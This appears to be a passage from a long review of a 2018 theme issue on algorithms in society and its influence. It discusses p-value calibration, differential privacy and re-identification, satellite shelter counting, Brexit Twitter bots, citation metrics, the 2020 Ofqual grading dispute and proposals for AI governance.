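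Susan Gruber and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen criticised the calibration of p-values in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2016. The method assumes that the bias in the result of interest comes from the same bell-shaped distribution as the biases in the controls. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen found that the method could produce too many false alarms if this assumption was badly wrong, and that it could also hide real effects, so they thought it was too early to use it routinely. Schuemie and co-authors defended the method in the same journal. In their 2018 paper they admit that they cannot be sure the assumption holds, but argue that detecting some of the bias is better than ignoring it all. This is a fair answer to the objection about false alarms but a weaker one to the objection about hidden effects, since a drug regulator may prefer a false alarm to a missed side effect.

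Researchers still use the method, with varying results. In *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, Conover, Albogami and colleagues (2025) repeated a study which had found that one class of diabetes drugs roughly halved the rate of hospital admissions for lung disease. The finding held after calibration, although the effect was weaker across a wider set of databases. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026), 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration. Afterwards, none of the controls was significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases studied. So many false positives made the uncalibrated results untrustworthy, but calibration cannot show whether it removed a weak real effect along with the bias.

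### When is a record anonymous?

Studies like these need the records of millions of patients, and the law usually lets organisations share such records once they are anonymous. Under the main American health privacy rule, HIPAA, one way to make records anonymous is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and dates of birth. Nissim and Wood (2018), in *Is privacy privacy?*, argue that rules of this kind guard mainly against one attack, in which someone matches the records to a list of names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had shown how easily that can work by matching "de-identified" hospital records from Massachusetts to the voter register by postcode, birth date and sex, and finding the records of the state's governor, William Weld.

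Removing more columns prevents that match but not later ones, so Nissim and Wood prefer a definition of privacy that does not depend on the type of attack. Differential privacy, which Nissim and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much one person's data can affect anything published. People can still draw conclusions about someone from general findings. If a study links wine to kidney disease in 60-year-old women, anyone who knows that Gertrude is 60 and drinks wine learns something about her health, but they would have learned the same if she had stayed out of the study.

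Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, gives the formal definition. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set T of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T].

The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of its patients have diabetes, and a snoop already knows about every patient except Ann. The count is 41 if Ann has diabetes and 40 if not, so the exact figure would reveal whether she has it. The clinic adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the chance of publishing a figure of 42 or more is 30.3 per cent if Ann has diabetes and 18.4 per cent if not. The first is 1.65 times the second, which is e^0.5, the largest ratio the definition allows. A snoop who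 started with even odds can end up at most 62 per cent sure.

These limits multiply with each publication. If the clinic publishes ten such figures that all depend on Ann's diagnosis, each with ε = 0.5, the permitted ratio rises to e^5, or about 148, and in the worst case the snoop could become 99 per cent sure. Nissim and Wood point out that privacy law generally doesn't account for this accumulation. Title 13, the statute that binds the US Census Bureau, treats each publication as simply safe or unsafe, and forbids any from which someone could identify an individual's data. On a very strict reading it would ban all census statistics, because each one reveals a little about individuals.

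Nissim reports that researchers at the Census Bureau reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 census tables, matched them to commercial databases and correctly re-identified 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population. The earlier estimate of the risk had been 0.003 per cent. Differential privacy would have limited the damage, but only with a small enough ε, and the mathematics does not determine how small. Nissim and Wood mention that some organisations have chosen settings that improve accuracy but could in principle leak a great deal.

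In later work Nissim and colleagues tried to prove "legal theorems", which state whether a technique meets a legal standard. They started with "singling out", which GDPR's recital 26 lists as a way to identify someone, and tested k-anonymity against it. A dataset is k-anonymous if enough detail has been removed that every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges. In 2014 the EU's data protection advisers had said that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, while differential privacy might not.

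Nissim and colleagues defined singling out as finding a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. Blind guessing can do this. For example, "born on 30 April" fits exactly one of 365 people with random birthdays about 37 per cent of the time. They therefore counted only descriptions so specific that a blind guess would almost never fit anyone. Differential privacy prevents singling out in this sense, but with typical k-anonymous data an attacker can still succeed about 37 per cent of the time. The details shared by a group of k records are often very specific already, so the attacker only has to add a random condition that picks out one of the k.

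Nissim concludes that k-anonymity does not meet GDPR's standard for anonymous data, the reverse of the advisers' view. The mathematical part of the argument is proved, but the legal part holds only if regulators and courts accept the definition of singling out. Differential privacy has passed only one necessary test, which may not be enough. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that data stripped of names can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling makes anonymity depend on what the recipient knows, whereas differential privacy's guarantee holds regardless.

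### Why genomes are harder

Azencott reviews the same problem for genomic data, which researchers need to share in large amounts to tailor treatment to patients' genes. Deleting patients' names does little to protect them because, as *Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction* points out, the whole genome is identifying. Obscuring the genome enough to hide the patient would make it much less useful. Patients can't replace a genome if it is stolen, and it also reveals parts of their relatives' genomes, even though the relatives haven't agreed to share them.

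Publishing only averages does not solve the problem either. Each participant pulls the average frequencies of many thousands of genetic variants very slightly towards their own. Someone who has a person's DNA profile can add up these shifts to work out whether that person took part. If the study was of patients with a disease, this also reveals the person's diagnosis. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence with multi-functional machine learning platform development for better healthcare*, Azencott covers remedies such as adding noise and computing on encrypted data, and wants to combine them with legal and ethical safeguards.

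The case for legal safeguards soon became stronger. In October 2018 Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* that searching one genealogy database of 1.28 million members would find a third cousin or closer relative for about 60 per cent of Americans of European descent. Such a match, combined with a family tree and a rough age and address, can be enough to identify someone who never took a DNA test, and hospitals cannot prevent this by editing their own files.

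### Counting shelters from space

Relief agencies often have too little data. After people flee a war or a flood, agencies estimate a camp's population by counting shelters in satellite images. This can take an experienced analyst several days, and a second analyst needs more time to check the count. In *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data*, Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues (2018) tested whether software could do the counting. They used 13 sets of images of 12 places in South Sudan, Iraq and Nigeria, with one camp shown twice, three years apart. Helpers traced 87,137 structures by hand to provide training data.

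The software was Mask R-CNN, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and marks which pixels belong to it. Quinn and colleagues tested it on each settlement after training it on the others, which is how an agency would have to use it on a new camp. They scored it by average precision, which reaches 1 if the software finds every structure without false detections. Scores averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.93 at K-18 in Iraq to 0.39 at Wau in South Sudan. A shelter three metres wide is only about six pixels across in the images, and Wau had more than 5,000 structures in 0.13 square kilometres, so the software could not separate neighbouring structures.

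Crowding does not fully explain the differences in scores between sites. Quinn and colleagues name Wau and Juba, the two most crowded sites, as the weakest, but Ngala in Nigeria scored lower than Juba in their results and was not much more crowded than the two best sites. Training the software on half of each settlement raised the mean score only to 0.78. Khaldiyah in Iraq improved from 0.78 to 0.92, but Ngala and Juba got worse.

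Quinn and colleagues recommend keeping human analysts in charge, because an agency mapping a new camp would not know beforehand whether it would be like K-18 or like Wau. An analyst would correct part of the software's map, and the software would learn from the corrections and redo the rest, until the analyst was satisfied. False detections are worse than missed shelters because they take longer to correct, and fixing a very poor first map takes more work than starting from scratch. Even with a perfect count, someone would have to visit the camp to find out whether anyone lives in the shelters, because satellite images cannot show this.

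*PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that several of the same researchers built for working this way. In *From innovation to implementation*, Jose, Mueen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 papers and reports on humanitarian AI and found that most systems were still prototypes or had only been tested on past data. Only three of the 57 scholarly publications among them dealt with conflict and displacement.

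### The accounts that vanished after the referendum

Quinn and colleagues could check their software against analysts' maps, but nobody has a comparable record of which social media accounts are fake. In *The Public Accountability of Social Platforms*, Bastos and Mercea (2018) look back on their own search for fake accounts, published online in October 2017 as *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*. To map opinion by constituency, they had been collecting tweets about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They noticed that more than 5 per cent of the accounts had disappeared after the vote, far more than in similar studies.

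Their data for the month around the vote contained about 10 million tweets from more than 800,000 accounts. To separate bots (accounts run by software) from people, they looked at signs such as how new the account was, how much it retweeted compared with what it wrote, and whether its name contained ordinary words. This left 13,493 accounts that looked like bots and had vanished. At least two belonged to real people, including the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos, whom Twitter had banned that July.

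More than 250 news articles covered the study, and MPs cited it in a debate on Russian interference. The House of Commons committee investigating fake news asked Twitter about the accounts, and Twitter replied in January 2018 that it had removed 71 per cent of them for breaking its spam rules. Bastos and Mercea call this partial outside validation. It is weaker than it sounds, because they had selected accounts that were already gone, which usually means that Twitter or the owner had removed them, and because people can break spam rules too. Facebook resisted releasing any data publicly.

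The findings were less alarming than the coverage. The bots could set off small and medium-sized chains of retweets faster than ordinary users, but their activity was minor compared with the whole conversation, and Bastos and Mercea found no evidence that they had substantially changed the debate on Twitter. The data are even weaker evidence about votes, because they do not show who saw a tweet, whether that person could vote in Britain, or whether and how they voted. Twitter's records also link each retweet only to the original message, so nobody can trace the path it took. Bastos and Mercea add that propaganda may work by confusing people or putting them off voting, without changing any opinion that shows up online. That may be true, but testing it requires evidence from outside Twitter, because finding no visible effect there would not count against the bots' influence.

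Counts of bots are uncertain as well. Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2022), in *Brexit and bots*, studied tweets about Brexit around the 2019 general election and found that the share of bots rose from about 2 per cent to 11 per cent on election day. Because they set their detector's threshold to label the most bot-like 7 per cent of users as bots, the rise is more informative than the share itself.

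To study influence on votes, researchers need to know what particular voters saw. Gregory Eady and colleagues did this for the 2016 American election by linking survey answers to the respondents' Twitter feeds. They reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to Russian accounts, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. No comparable study exists for the Brexit referendum. Even Bastos and Mercea's study would now be hard to repeat, because it depended on Twitter's free data feeds, which they had urged other platforms to match. Twitter, now called X, ended free access in 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

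## How has the issue been cited and used?

By mid-March 2026, the academic database Scopus had recorded 208 citations of *Artificial intelligence for the public sector*, by Mikhaylov, Esteve Laporta and Campion, or about 27 a year. Oswald's paper on administrative law had 92 by late August, or about 11 a year. Ranking either paper among the issue's thirteen articles would require citation figures for the other eleven.

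Some of the gap between the two probably reflects who was writing about AI. Many researchers in public management took up the subject after 2018, and they mostly publish in journals that Scopus covers. Lawyers publish more of their work in books and reports, which Scopus covers less fully. An article's Scopus count also does not change when a judge or a parliamentary committee relies on it.

A count also gives every citation the same weight. In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan examined the references in 30 physics papers and judged about two-fifths of them perfunctory, meaning that the citing paper did not really need them. About one in seven disputed the work they cited. An overview called "The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society" is easy to cite in a perfunctory way, because the title alone will support an opening sentence about how common algorithms have become.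 A statistician who tested the editors' warning about deleting gender from data, and found it wrong, would add the same amount to the count. Some citations are mistaken, such as the editors' own reference to Galit Shmueli's paper.

Some later works rely on the contributors' ideas. For example, the 2026 article on AI adjudication uses Hildebrandt's two kinds of regulation. Other works, such as the healthcare overview that mentions Azencott, only summarise a paper from the issue.

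A 2021 article in the *Yearbook of Medical Informatics* cites the 2018 depression study by Schuemie and colleagues, and the same five researchers wrote both. Self-citation is a standard reason for distrusting citation counts, but here the group was building on its earlier work. In 2019 all five, with others, published a comparison of first-line drugs for high blood pressure in *The Lancet*. It covered 4.9 million patients and 55 outcomes, and it used the same combination of propensity scores, negative controls and calibration as the depression study. Patients who started on thiazide diuretics had about 15 per cent fewer heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions for heart failure than those who started on ACE inhibitors, which doctors prescribed far more often.

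### Readers outside universities

Knowledge Hub, a website where British public-sector staff share material, also lists Oswald's paper under "Ethics and legal issues", in an entry last updated in June 2022. The listing shows that somebody thought the paper useful to colleagues, but not that any of them changed a procedure because of it.

Northumbria University's page for the paper lists two of Oswald's responses to official consultations on AI and data as related work. One was to *Data: a new direction*, the 2021 consultation in which the government asked whether to abolish the British version of Article 22. Ministers decided to rewrite the article instead, and the Data (Use and Access) Act did so. The other response was to a 2022 policy paper that proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. Oswald also served as specialist adviser to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee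 during its inquiry into the technology that police and courts use. Academics can influence policy considerably through this kind of work even if their papers are never cited.

The 2022 policy paper came close to Reed's advice, since it put off a general law and relied on existing rules and regulators. The resemblance alone does not show influence, because the government had its own reasons for that choice, including a wish to attract AI companies after Brexit. Showing that Reed's article influenced the decision would require a document or a witness connecting the two.

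### The Law Society's commission

In June 2018, two months before the papers came out, the Law Society of England and Wales set up a commission on algorithms in the justice system. Blacklaws chaired it, and the other commissioners were Olhede and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix. Michael Veale, whose work on fairness Olhede and Wolfe cite, drafted the commission's report. Blacklaws and Olhede had both contributed to the theme issue, but the commission took its own evidence, so its conclusions shouldn't be credited to the journal.

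The commission's report, *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, appeared in June 2019. Police forces were by then using software to recognise faces, predict where crime would happen and, as in Durham, score individual suspects. The commission found no explicit standards for such tools across England and Wales, and little openness about who was using which ones. It called for a national register of them. It wanted public bodies to declare the lawful basis for each system, be able to explain how it reached a particular decision, and keep control of design choices that are really political instead of leaving them to a supplier.

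The lawsuits Reed relies on and the courts Oswald relies on don't help a suspect who doesn't know that a risk score exists. A register would at least let a defence lawyer find out which tools a police force uses and ask whether any of them played a part in the case. It would not show how much weight an officer gave the score.

The government has since done part of this. In November 2021 it published a standard form for describing algorithmic tools, which was voluntary at first. In March 2022 the Lords committee that Oswald advised asked for the form to become compulsory and to cover everyone who uses such tools to apply the law, but ministers declined. In 2024 they introduced a requirement for central government departments, but it left out police forces, which had been the commission's main concern.

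### Exam grades in August 2020

The best-known British dispute over an algorithm since 2018 was about A-level grades, which decide most university places in England. The pandemic had stopped the exams in 2020, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, calculated the grades. According to *The algorithm will screw you*, a study of how Twitter users assigned blame for the results, 35.6 per cent of students had results one grade lower than their teachers had submitted, and another 3.5 per cent lost two or three grades. The government withdrew the results four days after their release on 13 August.

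Teachers had given Ofqual a grade for each pupil and had ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. For most classes Ofqual used only the ranking. It took the grades the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them if the current class had done better or worse in earlier exams than its predecessors, and assigned them in rank order. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's chemistry pupils had got an A in those years and none had got an A*, the top grade. This year's class of 20 did better in earlier exams, which raises the expected share of As to 15 per cent, so the class gets three. The pupil ranked fourth gets a B, even if the teacher thought the work deserved an A and the pupil's own earlier results were excellent.

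A few past results are a weak guide to grades, so for very small classes Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous. Private schools have more small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points on the previous year, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. Critics said the method was especially unfair to pupils from deprived areas, where a gifted student was more likely to be in a large class at a school with poor past results.

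Soon after the withdrawal, EPFL announced that the 2018 theme issue was now free to read and presented it as newly relevant. It pointed readers to Blacklaws on transparency and Oswald on the public sector. Olhede said that automated decisions could make many public functions cheaper "and in principle, transparent", and that "technical innovation relies on public adoption". She saw public acceptance as the key challenge. She wanted designers to code carefully and to tell people about the choices and trade-offs they had made.

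The case fits the second half of that advice better than the first. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, and its method was far simpler than the neural networks that worried speakers at the 2017 meeting. A pupil could find out why a grade had fallen. Many were angry because they understood the reason, which was that other people had done badly at their school in earlier years. Ofqual had put a high value on keeping grades comparable from one year to the next, and few families had heard that this would disadvantage individual pupils. Grades did become less comparable when the government went back to teachers' grades, with the share of A-level results in England at A or A* rising to 38 per cent, from about 25 per cent in 2019.

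Outside statisticians might have raised the problem earlier. The Royal Statistical Society, which Hetan Shah had run until that year, offered Ofqual two experts in the spring. Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement that, in the society's view, would have stopped them from commenting on the model for years, and the experts refused. Shah's argument that organisations should earn trust by making their systems trustworthy fits this failure better than the phrase "public acceptance", which can suggest that the system was sound and the public needed persuading.

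The dispute also exposed how uncertain Article 22 was. Ofqual maintained that it had made no automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers had supplied the rankings, but nobody checked whether a pupil's calculated grade was right before it went out. A student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, had begun a legal challenge with the campaign group Foxglove, but the government retreated, so no court ruled on the point. No court decided whether Ofqual had broken the older rules that Oswald describes either, though a fixed formula applied to hundreds of thousands of people would have been a good test of them.

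### The October 2018 theme issue on governing AI

Ten weeks after Olhede and Wolfe's introduction appeared, the same journal published the papers of another theme issue on much the same subject. Cath (2018) introduced it in *Governing artificial intelligence* by asking how to make AI accountable, fair and transparent as it spread into high-risk areas. Olhede and Wolfe's August issue covered topics from drug safety to refugee camps, while the October issue was limited to the ethical, legal and technical problems of governance.

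Several of its contributors took firmer positions than the August editors had. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, rejected the idea that some systems are inscrutable by nature. Kroll argued that someone chose each system's purpose, tested it and judged it fit for use, and that an outsider can examine those choices even when the inner workings are hard to follow. This offers a way around the editors' worry that nobody may be able to isolate the deciding factor in a complex model, but it helps less when a claimant disputes a single decision. Paul Nemitz, an official at the European Commission, argued that codes of ethics could not replace law, because only law has democratic backing and can be enforced against powerful companies. Olhede and Wolfe had recommended standards as a "soft approach" where regulation lagged.

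Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, take a position between those views. They describe a sequence in which ethical principles lead to standards and standards lead to regulation. They list ten sets of principles for robots and AI up to December 2017, beginning with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Seven of the ten appeared in 2017. But they write that "principles are not practice", and they found little evidence of good practice.

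Winfield and Jirotka also explain how a voluntary standard can become binding, which the August introduction hardly discusses. A government can make compliance a condition of its contracts, and suppliers then have to impose the standard on their own suppliers. Where safety is at stake, a regulator can refuse to license any system that fails to meet the standard. Olhede and Wolfe had suggested linking companies' ethics boards to an independent body. Winfield and Jirotka say that a company that wants credit for its board should publish the board's membership, its terms of reference and evidence of what it has done, which is easier to check.

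Counts taken from a single database on the same day would show which of the two issues scholars cite more. But they would combine quite different uses, since scholars can cite Cath's introduction simply to support a general remark about AI governance, and Olhede and Wolfe's for one about algorithms. Tracing particular proposals is more informative. Winfield and Jirotka describe a draft IEEE standard, P7001, that would set measurable levels of transparency for different groups, so that a user might get a plain explanation and an accident investigator a detailed record. The IEEE approved the standard in 2021, but it remains voluntary, so its effect depends on whether buyers and regulators require it.

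They also recommended that driverless cars have an equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators, because people trust airliners partly because of the thorough, public inquiries that follow a crash. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for such inspectors, whose job is to find out what went wrong and reduce the risk of a repeat, not to decide who was to blame. Under Reed's approach, an investigation serves the victim's claim for compensation and may end once the insurer has paid, whereas an inspector can continue until the cause is clear and then warn the owners of every other car running the same software.
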